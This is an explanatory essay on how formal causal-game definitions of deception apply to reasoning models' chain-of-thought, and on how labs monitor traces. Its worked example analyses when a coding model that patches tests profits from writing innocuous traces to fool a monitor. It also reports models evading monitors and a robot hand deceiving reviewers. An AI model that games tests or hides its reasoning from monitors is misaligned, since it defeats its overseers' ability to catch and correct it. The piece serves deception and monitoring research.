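# Chain-of-thought text as action, observation or internal state in formal accounts of AI deception

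## Reasoning traces, their readers and three ways to model them

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write intermediate text before it answers. Most researchers call this text a chain of thought (CoT), though it is also called a reasoning trace, or just a trace. A trace can run to many pages, and it often contains plans, false starts and remarks about the task that don't appear in the answer. Safety researchers therefore read traces for signs that a model is about to cheat or mislead someone.

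Other researchers have been working on a definition of deception exact enough to apply to an AI system. They write it in terms of causal graphs and games, and anyone applying it has to specify first which things in a situation the system decides. The system plainly decides its answer to a user. The trace is harder to classify because the model produces it and then takes it as input, and the text is also a stage in the computation that leads to the answer.

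### How a model produces a trace

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives the text so far (the context) and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities, with each token's probability proportional to *e* raised to the power of its score. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A separate sampling step then draws one token according to these probabilities and adds it to the end of the context, and the model runs again on the longer text.

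The whole trace comes out of this loop, and so does the answer. At some point the model emits a marker that closes the trace, and what follows is the answer, or a command to some outside tool. Write *c* for the prompt, *z*₁, *z*₂, …, *z*ₙ for the tokens of the trace and *a* for the answer. The probability of a given trace *z* is then a product,

P(*z* | *c*) = P(*z*₁ | *c*) × P(*z*₂ | *c*, *z*₁) × … × P(*z*ₙ | *c*, *z*₁, …, *z*ₙ₋₁),

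and the answer comes from P(*a* | *c*, *z*). Training has fixed the network's weights by this point, so the odds for the next token depend on the text so far and on nothing else. (Software usually stores intermediate results from earlier tokens to save time, but it could recompute them from the text.) The draw itself adds something that the network did not settle. Two runs on the same prompt can part ways at the fifth token, and the network has no access to how a draw went until the token arrives as input to the next run.

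Chain of thought began as a prompting technique. According to *A step by step introduction to chain of thought monitorability*, a plain-language explainer, Google Brain researchers found in 2022 that models did better on arithmetic and other reasoning tasks when prompted to work step by step. OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1, in 2024.

The loop gives such a model a place to keep intermediate results. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper with some forty authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, describe the trace as working memory. Their argument rests on the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all frontier systems, in which information moves only from earlier layers to later ones within one run. A result from the late layers can get back to the early layers only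 as a written token, so a long enough chain of reasoning steps must pass through the text somewhere. Korbak and colleagues add that people can by default understand this text, because training on human writing leaves models with a strong tendency to use language roughly as people do. They also caution that a model may or may not write down its reasoning on an easy task, and that on a hard one the trace might hold only the harmless part of it.

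Newer designs may weaken the argument. Forkast, a trade-press outlet, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth, which sends a model's activations (the numbers inside the network) through the same layers repeatedly before it produces a token. Some safety researchers think Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text than earlier models did, according to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026). Such a model still writes one token at a time, but it can do more of the work between tokens.

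### Who reads it

Every trace has at least one reader, the model itself, because the model takes its own earlier text as input. The explainer compares the trace to notes that the model passes to itself.

A monitor is a person or program that reads the trace and decides whether to flag the model's conduct. Korbak and colleagues describe an automated monitor that may see other material alongside the trace. After a flag, the developer can block the response, replace it with a safer action or examine the case further.

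During training, a grader sometimes reads the trace too. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The grader is often itself a language model, and if it sees the trace as well as the answer, it may reward traces for how they look. OpenAI aims to keep traces away from its graders, and it repeated that aim in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* after discovering that graders had seen them in some of its training runs. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that the same accident affected 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes for three Anthropic models, Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A grader's score changes the weights and therefore the model's future traces,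 whereas a monitor acts on the current run.

DeepSeek shows users the trace for its R1 model, while OpenAI withholds the full text. Korbak and colleagues decline to recommend either practice. Showing users the trace lets them report problems in it, but also gives the developer a reason to train the trace to look safe.

### How laboratories use traces

Laboratories now routinely read traces to oversee their agents. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report from the UK AI Security Institute, say it is common for one language model to review another's actions, its trace or both. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) compares the systems that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind run on their own internal agents and finds that all of them depend on reading the models' reasoning.

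By 18 August 2026, OpenAI required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the tool actions, the available reasoning and the full sequence of events. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI treats monitorability, roughly how well an overseer can tell what a model is doing, as a core part of its safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough to train or use. According to the same paper, OpenAI expects models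 to become harder to monitor through their traces as they grow more intelligent.

Some of that decline has already happened. OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (2026), when it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, that Astra controls its own trace better than GPT-5.6 Sol does and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. The evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed it to do so, and therefore shows more about the model's ability to evade them than its tendency to.

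It is also unclear how much a trace helps the monitor that reads it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes reading traces as potentially far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports a British test with the opposite result. Among records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation, a monitor built on GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% when it saw only the record of actions and 51% when it also saw the full trace. OpenAI's system card gives neither the number of records nor a reason for the difference, so the result may not apply in other settings. But if something in the traces made the monitor more lenient, the monitored model may have deceived it.

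### Causal graphs and their variables

An exact answer needs a way of writing the situation down. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, use a structural causal game, which is a graph whose points are variables and whose arrows show what depends on what. No chain of arrows leads back to where it started. The variables come in three kinds:

- A chance variable takes its value according to probabilities that the game itself lays down.
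- A decision variable belongs to an agent, and the agent's policy supplies the probabilities.
- A utility variable also belongs to an agent. It is a number, and the agent picks its policy to make the expected total of its utilities as large as possible.

Their first example is a small war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak. It knows its own strength and either defends or retreats. An opponent sees that move but not the signaller's strength, and then attacks or holds back. The opponent scores 1 for attacking a weak signaller or holding back against a strong one, and 0 otherwise. The signaller scores 2 if the opponent holds back, plus 1 if it defends when strong or retreats when weak.

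In the diagram, a circle represents the signaller's strength, squares represent the agents' moves and diamonds represent their scores. Solid arrows run to each diamond from whatever affects that score. Dotted arrows, called information links, run from the strength to the signaller's move and from the signaller's move to the opponent's. Each information link shows what an agent knows when it decides, and the variable where the link starts is an observation for that agent. The agent can ignore an observation, as a signaller that always defends ignores its own strength.

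The arrows affect which policy is best. Suppose the opponent attacks only a signaller that retreats. If the signaller always defends, it scores 3 points when it is strong and 2 when it is weak, an average of 2.9. If it shows its true type, it scores 3 and 1, an average of 2.8, so it does better by bluffing when it is weak. Sahbane and colleagues also train the signaller on a version of the graph without the dotted arrow between the two moves. There, the signaller's move can't influence the opponent and affects only whether it gets the point for suiting its type, so it learns the honest policy.

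### Three drawings of the same text

A reasoning model and its monitor mostly fit easily into this kind of graph. The prompt is a chance variable. The answer is the model's decision, whether to flag is the monitor's decision, and the model and the monitor each have a utility. A dotted arrow runs from the trace to the monitor's decision because the monitor reads the trace. This leaves open what kind of variable the trace is.

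If the trace is drawn as a decision, it is a square like the signaller's move, and the model's policy sets the probability of each possible text to serve the model's utility. If it is drawn as an observation, it is a circle with a dotted arrow into the answer. The model then reads the text in its context, and its answer depends on that text much as the signaller's move depends on its own strength. If the trace is treated as internal state, it belongs with the activations inside the step from prompt to answer, and the model neither chooses it for its effects nor receives it from outside. The tokens and their probabilities are the same in all three cases, so the product formula for P(*z* | *c*) does not distinguish the drawings.

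One reason to call the trace a decision is that it comes out of the same loop as the answer, which nobody hesitates to call a decision. One reason to call it an observation is that every token, once drawn, returns to the model as input, as the user's words do. The case for internal state starts from a remark by Korbak and colleagues that training which rewards only the final answer treats the trace largely as it treats activations, shaping it only through its contribution to a good result.

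Korbak and colleagues describe the trace in all of these ways. They call it working memory in one passage and a latent variable in another, and elsewhere they warn that future models may deliberately obfuscate it, which sounds like a decision. They did not need to choose between these descriptions, because a monitor can catch misconduct whichever one is right.

Anyone who accuses a model of deception needs to settle whether its reasoning trace is an action, an observation or an internal state. Under the definition that Sahbane and colleagues use, deceiving means, roughly, causing another agent's decision on purpose while that agent holds a false belief that the deceiver does not share. A misleading trace can therefore be the deceptive act itself only if the formal account treats the trace as something the model chooses.

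## What a formal definition of deception requires

A definition of deception for causal graphs has to express belief and intention as conditions that someone can check against the graph, its probabilities and the agents' policies. Sahbane and colleagues take their definitions from earlier work by Ward and others. These definitions refer only to behavior, so a person can apply them without first deciding whether a machine has a mind. Sahbane and colleagues illustrate each one with the war game, which can be adapted to a reasoning trace with few changes.

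### The test-patching example

A coding model has to make a program's failing tests pass. It ends up with a real fix with probability 0.9 and a patch with probability 0.1. A patch here means code that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected answers without correcting the fault. The model knows which kind of code it has. It writes either an ordinary trace, which reads like routine debugging, or a candid one, which states that the code only games the tests. A monitor sees the trace but not the code, and either passes the work or flags it.

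In a real run, the model writes the trace first, and the trace helps shape the code. The example simplifies this by choosing the kind of code at random, so the model decides only the trace.

The monitor scores 1 for passing a real fix or flagging a patch, and 0 otherwise. The model scores 2 if the monitor passes its work. It scores 1 more for writing the trace that comes naturally, which is a candid trace for a patch and an ordinary one for a fix. The extra point represents any tendency the model has to describe what it is really doing. If the monitor passes ordinary traces and flags candid ones, the model's scores are as follows.

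| Model's policy | Real fix (0.9) | Patch (0.1) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always write the ordinary trace | 3 | 2 | 2.9 |
| Honesty: ordinary about a fix, candid about a patch | 3 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Honesty, with a pass guaranteed | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |

The model's best reply to this monitor is to always write the ordinary trace. The monitor's policy is also a best reply, because a trace that never varies carries no information and passing is right nine times in ten. The two policies therefore form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by changing only its own policy.

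The result doesn't depend much on the exact numbers. If a pass is worth *r* to the model, a natural trace is worth *n*, and the probability of a patch is *p*, then always writing the ordinary trace beats honesty by *p*(*r* − *n*), here 0.1 × (2 − 1) = 0.1. The model therefore bluffs whenever *r* is greater than *n*. But if more than half of the programs were patches, a monitor given the model's policy would do better to flag ordinary traces too, and bluffing every time would stop working.

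### Belief

Under the definition, an agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition was true, and would act differently if it had observed that the proposition was false.

In a run where the code is a patch, the monitor passes the work because the trace is ordinary. If the monitor could see the code, it would pass a real fix and flag a patch. It is therefore acting as it would if it had seen a real fix, and not as it would if it had seen a patch, so it falsely believes that the code is a real fix.

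Even if the monitor knows that one ordinary trace in ten comes with a patch, it still counts as believing, because the definition has no degrees of confidence. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, call this notion acceptance, which means acting as though one were certain. They note that, as a consequence, an agent cannot believe a proposition and its negation at once, or hold a false belief about something it directly observes. They also note that if an agent behaves the same way whether a proposition is true or false, nobody can tell from its behavior what it believes about that proposition.

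The monitor would hold its false belief even without a trace, since most programs are real fixes and it would pass them all. The ordinary trace only keeps the monitor from learning what a candid trace would have revealed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of deception (2008) discusses whether deception must aim at creating false beliefs or can consist in preventing true ones. Under Sahbane and colleagues' definition, the target only has to hold the false belief, wherever it came from, so the monitor qualifies.

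### Intention

According to Sahbane and colleagues, an agent intends an outcome if some other policy would be at least as good for it were that outcome guaranteed. With the monitor as it is, the model prefers always writing the ordinary trace (2.9) to honesty (2.8). If a pass were guaranteed, honesty would earn 3.0 and the model would switch to it. The model therefore writes ordinary traces in order to pass, so it intends the pass under this definition.

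Side effects fail this test. Suppose patches break a customer's software after they ship, but this doesn't affect the model's score. Guaranteeing the breakage would leave the score for honesty at 2.8, so the model doesn't intend the breakage, even if it could have predicted it.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) develops the comparison into a full definition. It uses structural causal influence models, which are like structural causal games with a single agent. In the example, the monitor's policy becomes a fixed rule in the model's environment. A setting assigns a value to every chance variable, and a setting and a policy together determine every other value. The example has two settings, one in which the code is a fix and one in which it is a patch.

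Let π be the policy that the agent follows and *O* a variable. The agent intentionally causes the outcome of *O* in a given setting if the following conditions hold:

1. There is a set of variables *Y* that includes *O*. Each variable in *Y* has its own set of settings, and the given setting is among those for *O*. Call the whole collection of settings *W*.
2. There is another policy π′ that the agent could have followed instead, such that

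   E[*U* under π] ≤ E[*U* under π′, with *Y* held in *W* at its values under π],

   where E is the expected value and *U* is the agent's total utility.
3. No smaller choice of variables or settings satisfies the inequality.

In the example, π is always writing the ordinary trace, π′ is honesty and *Y* contains only the monitor's decision. The left side of the inequality is 2.9. If we hold the monitor's decision at "pass" in both settings, the right side is 3.0, so the inequality holds. It also holds if we guarantee the pass only when the code is a patch, because an honest model with a real fix passes anyway. If we guarantee the pass only when the code is a real fix, the right side stays at 2.8 and the inequality fails. The smallest set of settings that satisfies the inequality therefore contains only the patch setting. So the model intentionally causes the pass when the code is a patch,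 but not when it is a real fix.

The third condition also excludes the customer's broken software from *Y*. The inequality would still hold if someone added the breakage to *Y* alongside the monitor's decision, but it also holds without the breakage.

*Y* may contain several variables because agents can act for several reasons. Ward and colleagues give the example of a woman who donates to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction. Allowing several variables matters in a variant of test-patching where ordinary text comes naturally to the model whatever the code is, so any ordinary trace earns the extra point. Always writing the ordinary trace then earns 3.0. Honesty would earn only 2.9 even if a pass were guaranteed, so on the simple comparison the model does not intend the pass.

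The full definition can give the opposite verdict. Suppose the graph shows the reward for a pass and the point for a natural trace as separate utility variables. If we hold both the monitor's decision and the natural-trace point in the patch setting, honesty earns 3.0 and the inequality holds. Holding only the decision gives 2.9 and holding only the point gives 2.8, so neither is enough. The pass is now one of two reasons for the ordinary trace, so the model intends the pass under this definition. That verdict is debatable, since this model would write the same text if nobody were reading.

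The calculations so far use the model's utility, which an outsider rarely knows, so Ward and colleagues give a behavioral version of the definition. Researchers hold an outcome fixed and see whether the agent changes its policy. If it does, the agent intended the outcome, subject to the same minimality requirement. Ward and colleagues prove that this version agrees with the full definition if the agent chooses a best policy whenever an outcome is fixed this way and follows π over the alternative only when π earns strictly more utility.

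The behavioral version was tested on GPT-4. Instructed to get a user to say "banana", GPT-4 hinted at the word, stopped once the user had said it, and kept hinting if the user said "apple". By this test, it intended the user to say "banana" but not "apple". In one trial, GPT-4 was also told to write out its internal reasoning before each message. The graph of the chat has variables for the prompt, the message, the user's reply and the utility, but none for the reasoning.

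Another trial shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Read literally, the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make C-4. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have connected the instructions with C-4 until the user named it. Alternatively, the new wording may have changed how GPT-4 weighed being helpful against being harmless.

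The same thing could happen with a reasoning trace. A researcher could promise the coding model a pass and see whether it becomes candid about its patches. But the model would also learn something about the monitor from the promise, and the trace might change for that reason. Tests of belief have a similar weakness. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a language model may treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. A researcher who changes the description may then be unable to tell whether the model's belief has changed or only its role.

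### The path from decision to utility

Part of the definition depends only on the graph's arrows, not on the numbers needed to check the inequality. Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome of *O*, the graph must contain a chain of arrows from the agent's decision through *O* to one of the agent's utilities.

The proof uses the third condition. If there is no chain from the decision to *O*, then *O* has the same value under π and π′ in every setting, so holding it at its value under π changes nothing. We could remove *O* from *Y* and the inequality would still hold, so *Y* was not minimal. If there is no chain from *O* to any utility, then holding *O* fixed cannot change the agent's score, and again we could remove it from *Y*.

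They also prove a converse, that for any graph containing such a chain, some choice of probabilities and functions makes the agent intend an outcome of *O*. The arrows alone can therefore rule out that an agent intends an outcome, but they can't confirm it.

In the test-patching example, the chain runs from the trace to the monitor's decision to the model's score. If the monitor passes everything it sees, the arrow from the trace to the monitor remains, because the monitor still reads the trace, but the outcome is the same under every policy. Ward and colleagues also show that an agent cannot intentionally cause an outcome that none of its policies would change. So if the model kept writing ordinary traces about its patches, it would not be deceiving this monitor, however misleading the traces were.

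### Checking the conditions for deception

Sahbane and colleagues combine belief and intention into a definition of deception. An agent *S* deceives an agent *T* about a proposition if:

1. *S* intentionally causes *T*'s decision;
2. *T* has a false belief about the proposition;
3. *S* does not believe the proposition.

Here *S* is the coding model, *T* is the monitor and the proposition is that the code is a real fix. When the code is a patch and the trace is ordinary, the model intentionally causes the monitor to pass the code, so the first condition holds. The second holds because the monitor falsely believes the code is a real fix.

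Sahbane and colleagues describe deception in words as intentionally causing a false belief, but the first condition of their formal definition requires *S* to intend *T*'s decision, not necessarily the false belief. The difference hardly matters in this example, because the false belief makes the monitor pass a patch.

The third condition is harder to apply. The model would write the ordinary trace whether it observed a fix or a patch, so it fails the second half of the test for belief. It therefore does not believe that the code is a real fix, which satisfies the condition. By the same reasoning, though, it doesn't believe that the code is a patch either, so its behavior reveals no belief about the code.

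A slip in the 2023 paper is easy to miss for this reason. When the paper checks the war game against the definition of deception, it gives the third condition as the signaller not believing that it is weak. "Weak" should be "strong", because the opponent falsely believes that the signaller is strong. The condition with "weak" is also true, since a signaller that always defends believes neither proposition, but it isn't the one the definition requires. The paper's algorithm for checking deception tests the right proposition.

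The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* describes a similar choice in the philosopher Thomas Carson's definition of lying. The definition could require that a liar believes the statement is false, or only that the liar doesn't believe it is true. Carson prefers the weaker requirement, which also covers a speaker who has no view either way. Sahbane and colleagues' third condition is weak in the same sense.

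Stricter definitions give different results. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) holds that a deceiver must privately maintain an accurate representation of the facts. The coding model has the relevant information, but its traces contain no evidence that it uses that information. A researcher would have to look for evidence elsewhere, for instance by rewarding the model for correctly reporting which kind of code it had written.

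Starace and colleagues restate the third condition for algorithms and add that the algorithm's behavior would differ if the proposition were true. If the trace is the only behavior we count, the coding model doesn't meet this version, because it writes the same trace about a fix and a patch, so it would not be deceptive. That seems a bad result, because a model could fall outside the definition by bluffing every time. The weaker condition avoids this problem, but we can infer very little from it about what the model believes.

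### A definition without beliefs or goals

In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than the truth. An AI system meets this definition if it regularly behaves in ways that tend to produce false beliefs, and does so as a result of optimizing for something other than truth. The system doesn't need to have beliefs or goals. For reducing risk, they think the relevant question is whether people would call the same behavior deceptive in a human.

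One example from Park and colleagues is a simulated robot hand that OpenAI researchers trained to grasp a ball. Human reviewers watched through a camera and approved successful grasps. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the ball, which made it look as if it had grasped the ball, and the reviewers approved. Park and colleagues count this as deception even though the robot had no explicit awareness of the reviewers. To apply the formal definition, we would also need to know what the robot would have done if approval had been guaranteed.

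The coding model that always writes the ordinary trace is also deceptive under Park and colleagues' definition. Every patch leaves the monitor with a false belief, and the pattern comes from optimizing for a pass. The variant in which ordinary text comes naturally probably qualifies too, since their definition includes systems that mislead people by imitating training data. They also include unfaithful reasoning, in which a model's explanation misrepresents what produced its answer. They acknowledge the objection that such a system may not know it is producing false beliefs.

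Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, argues that behavior which looks deceptive is weak evidence about its cause. He imagines a program that flips two coins. One determines whether it trades on insider information, and the other determines whether it admits this to the user. In a quarter of runs the program trades and does not admit it. Nothing in the program selects the false report for its effect on the user, and biasing the coins to make that combination more common would not change this.

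Park and colleagues can answer that two fair coins produce false beliefs only by coincidence. Biased coins would produce them regularly but still wouldn't be pursuing anything. However, giving that answer requires knowing that coins are producing the reports, which the outputs alone might not reveal. Shkolnikov concludes that Park and colleagues' definition is useful for classifying risk but too coarse to identify the mechanism behind a behavior.

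The two definitions seem to suit different purposes. A regulator deciding whether a coding model needs extra safeguards can use Park and colleagues' definition, because the monitor passes the same bad code whatever led the model to write the misleading trace. A developer who wants to correct the model also needs to know why it wrote the trace. If the prospect of a pass explains the ordinary traces, changing what the model gains from a pass should change them. If the model picked up the habit from its training text, the developer would do better to change that text. The formal definition separates these explanations by comparing what the model does with what it would do if the pass were guaranteed, though the variant with two reasons shows that it doesn't always do so cleanly.

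### Which conditions need the trace to be a decision

The calculations so far treat the trace as the model's decision. Suppose instead that the same text appears with the same probabilities, but the model does not choose it for its effects.

The monitor's false belief would not change, because the monitor responds to the text it reads. A process that produced ordinary traces for any other reason would mislead it about the same patches. Whether the code is actually a fix does not depend on the trace either.

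The third condition depends partly on whether we treat the trace as a decision. We infer an agent's beliefs from its decisions, so if the trace isn't one, we have to infer the model's beliefs from another decision, such as its answer. The test-patching example has no other decision to infer them from, so the condition holds by default.

Whether the model can intend the monitor's pass depends entirely on whether the trace is a decision. By the path theorem, this intention requires a chain of arrows from one of the model's decisions to the monitor's decision and on to the model's score. The monitor sees only the trace, and chance determines the kind of code. If the trace is not a decision, no such chain exists, so the first condition fails and the model has not deceived the monitor. Park and colleagues' definition still applies if the misleading pattern comes from optimizing for something other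 than truth.

Whether the chain-of-thought trace is a decision depends on whether the model would write it differently if it had different effects. Ward and colleagues' theorem covers graphs with a single decision, but a reasoning model that chooses both its trace and its answer makes at least two.

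## The trace as an action

A reasoning model may write a particular line in its trace because the line helps it reach a better answer or because the line affects what a monitor does. In a causal graph, the first effect reaches the model's score through the answer, and the second reaches it through the monitor's decision.

Writing the trace would count as an action whether the model writes for the monitor or to help itself think. But the formal definition of deception requires the model to cause the monitor's decision on purpose, so a claim that it deceived the monitor needs evidence that it writes for the monitor. A student who fills a page with wrong guesses while working out a sum is acting deliberately, but hasn't lied to a teacher who later picks up the page.

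### A decision process with thoughts

Reinforcement-learning researchers usually describe a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), written ⟨*S*, *A*, *p*, *r*, *γ*⟩. *S* is the set of states the world can be in and *A* is the set of actions. The function *p* gives the probability of each next state after an action, and *r* gives the reward. The discount factor *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward for every step of delay. If *γ* is 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 after one step and 0.81 after two. The value *v* of a state is the expected total discounted reward from following a given policy from that state.

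Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, extend this to a thought MDP, ⟨*S*, *A*, *p*, *r*, *γ*, *T*, *C*, *p*ₜ⟩, where *T* is a set of thought states, *C* is a set of thought actions, and *p*ₜ gives the next thought state. At each step, the policy takes the world state and the current thought state as input and selects either an ordinary action from *A* or a thought action from *C*. Only ordinary actions can change the world state or produce reward, and only thought actions change the thought state.

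To apply this to a language model, Hanna and Corrado sort its tokens by whether they affect how a grader evaluates the response. Tokens that do are ordinary actions, and tokens that don't are thought actions. When DeepSeek trained R1 on problems with checkable solutions, the text inside the reasoning block did not go to the program that checked the answer, so that text consists of thought actions. (DeepSeek also rewarded R1 for opening and closing the block correctly, so the markers themselves did count toward the reward.)

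Hanna and Corrado make three further assumptions. Each thought action has only one possible result, as when a chosen token is added to the text. Rewards are never negative, because otherwise an agent might keep thinking to put off a penalty. And the agent can reach some positive reward from every state, because otherwise it would have no reason to prefer acting to thinking.

### When a policy selects thoughts

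Under these assumptions, an optimal policy never thinks. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an optimal policy takes a thought action in world state *s* and thought state *τ*. Thoughts earn nothing, so after some number *k* of them the policy must reach a thought state *τ*\* in which it acts. The value of the starting point is then

*v*(*s*, *τ*) = *γ*ᵏ *v*(*s*, *τ*\*).

But the agent could behave from the start as it will behave after thinking. It would then collect the same rewards *k* steps sooner, when they are worth more, so the policy was not optimal.

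Models do learn to think, and Hanna and Corrado trace this to the policy that a model has when reinforcement learning begins. They analyze policy iteration, a procedure that works out the value of the current policy and then switches to a better action wherever there is one. Suppose the current policy takes an ordinary action in (*s*, *τ*), and a thought action would lead to thought state *τ*′. Policy iteration selects the thought only if

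*γ* *v*(*s*, *τ*′) > *r*(*s*, *a*) + *γ* E[*v*(*s*′, *τ*)] for every ordinary action *a*,

where *s*′ is the next state of the world. For the action that the policy currently takes, the right side is just *v*(*s*, *τ*). It follows that *v*(*s*, *τ*′) is greater than *v*(*s*, *τ*), which is their theorem. Policy iteration selects a thought only when the policy already does better from the new thought state than from the old one. The reverse does not hold, because a small improvement might not make up for the delay.

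Hanna and Corrado illustrate this with a corridor of ten positions and a reward at the right-hand end. The agent has two thought states. At first it always walks toward the reward in the good state and away from it in the bad one. For an agent in the bad state, five moves from a reward of 1, the current policy is worth 0. Switching thought states and then walking right is worth 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, so policy iteration selects the thought. Once the agent has also learned to walk right in the bad state, walking right immediately is worth 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, and policy iteration stops selecting the thought. In their simulation, the agent had stopped thinking near the reward after four rounds and everywhere after ten.

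A language model may never reach the stage at which it stops thinking. The optimal policy in the proof can give the right answer immediately, however hard the problem is. But a real network can do only limited computation before it produces a token, which is why Korbak and colleagues describe the trace as working memory. Hanna and Corrado leave limited-capacity agents for future work, but on a hard enough problem such an agent would presumably still benefit from thoughts after training.

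The researchers checked the theorem's condition on eleven open models by asking for the sum of five four-digit numbers. When asked directly, no model was right more than 7.2% of the time. When the prompt also contained running totals written by the researchers, which left the models a much easier sum, accuracy ranged from 28.5% to 96.1%. The result shows that helpful text raises a model's expected reward, but not that a model would choose to write it.

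A smaller experiment does show an agent choosing its thoughts. Hanna and Corrado trained an agent on a grid to walk to the lower right corner after the symbol A and to the upper left corner after the symbol B. They then rewarded it for visiting the lower right corner and then the upper left. An agent that could output the symbols learned this task much faster than one that could not, even though the symbols did not affect the grid. After training, it output A, walked to the lower right, output B and walked to the upper left. Only the agent read the symbols, and reinforcement learning selected them for their effect on what it did next. If a reasoning model's trace works this way, writing it is an action.

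### Internal and external actions

Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, also treat reasoning as an action. Their framework, CoALA, describes programs built around a language model. It borrows from older designs such as Soar, in which an action could change the program's memory or move a motor. CoALA's external actions include controlling a robot, navigating a website and talking to a person. Its internal actions read or write the agent's memories. Retrieval reads from long-term memory, and learning writes to it. Reasoning, which includes writing a trace, reads from and writes to working memory, which holds whatever the agent needs for its current decision.

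CoALA uses "action" in a weaker sense than a thought MDP does. In each of CoALA's decision cycles, program code sets out a series of reasoning and retrieval steps that propose and compare things the agent might do. The agent then carries out one external action or one learning action. The agent reasons to make this choice, but it need not have chosen reasoning over anything else. In a thought MDP, the policy chooses between thinking and acting by their expected reward, so thinking is much closer to a decision variable in a causal game.

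CoALA's boundary between internal and external actions is also hard to apply when a monitor reads the trace. Sumers and colleagues class text that updates working memory as internal and dialogue with people or other agents as external. The tokens in a monitored trace update the model's working memory and also reach another agent. Whether they count as dialogue depends on whether the model takes that agent into account when writing them.

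### A monitor that affects the reward

Hanna and Corrado do not model a monitor. The argument in this subsection is an inference from their definitions, not a result they prove.

If the training reward depends on the verdict of a monitor that reads the trace, then the reward for submitting an answer depends on the thought state at that moment, which the thought MDP rules out. By Hanna and Corrado's criterion, the trace tokens are no longer thought actions, because they affect how the response is evaluated. The proof also fails, because it relies on the agent being able to skip its thoughts and collect the same rewards sooner, and an agent that skips its trace now gives the monitor something different to read.

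In a version of test-patching without the extra point for a natural trace, the only reward is 2 for a pass. Suppose the coding model has already made a patch, the monitor flags any work without a trace, and writing an ordinary trace takes one step. With a discount factor of 0.9, submitting at once earns 0, and writing the trace first earns 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The best policy is therefore to write the trace, even though it does not improve the code. If the monitor instead passed half of the work without a trace, submitting at once would have an expected reward of 1. Writing a trace first would then be better only if it took six steps or fewer, since 2 × 0.9⁶ is about 1.06 and 2 × 0.9⁷ is about 0.96.

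None of this applies if the monitor runs only after training and its flags never affect the reward. The trace can still be an action, but training has selected it for its effect on the answer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) attributes a related argument to Korbak and colleagues and to Shah and Dragan, who hold that traces are useful for oversight because training has shaped them to help with the answer rather than to look a certain way.

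A trace can also affect the reward without being aimed at a monitor. For example, the reward could include a penalty for long traces, and in the full test-patching example it includes an extra point for a natural trace. To find out whether a model writes its trace for the monitor, a researcher has to vary the monitor while keeping the other sources of reward fixed.

### The adaptation test

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water as well as anything could, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

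In one of their examples, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse goes right, it finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If someone moves the cheese so that it is on the left with probability 0.9, that figure falls to 0.3, and a mouse that learns of the change will go left.

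Kenton and colleagues formalize this by giving every variable in the graph a second variable, its mechanism, which determines how the first variable responds to its causes. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's policy, and the mechanism of a monitor's verdict is the monitor's rule. A mechanism intervention is a lasting change to one of these, such as moving the cheese for every future trial, so that the agent can learn about it and adapt. Moving the cheese in a single trial after the mouse has finished learning is a different kind of intervention, one the mouse cannot adapt to.

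To test whether a variable *V* adapts to another variable *W* for the sake of its own effects, and whether the agent values *W* in itself, a researcher can proceed as follows:

1. Hold all the other mechanisms fixed, change the mechanism of *W*, and see whether the mechanism of *V* changes.
2. Cut *V*'s effects by making everything that depends directly on *V* stop responding to it. Change the mechanism of *W* again. If *V* no longer adapts, it was adapting because of its effects.
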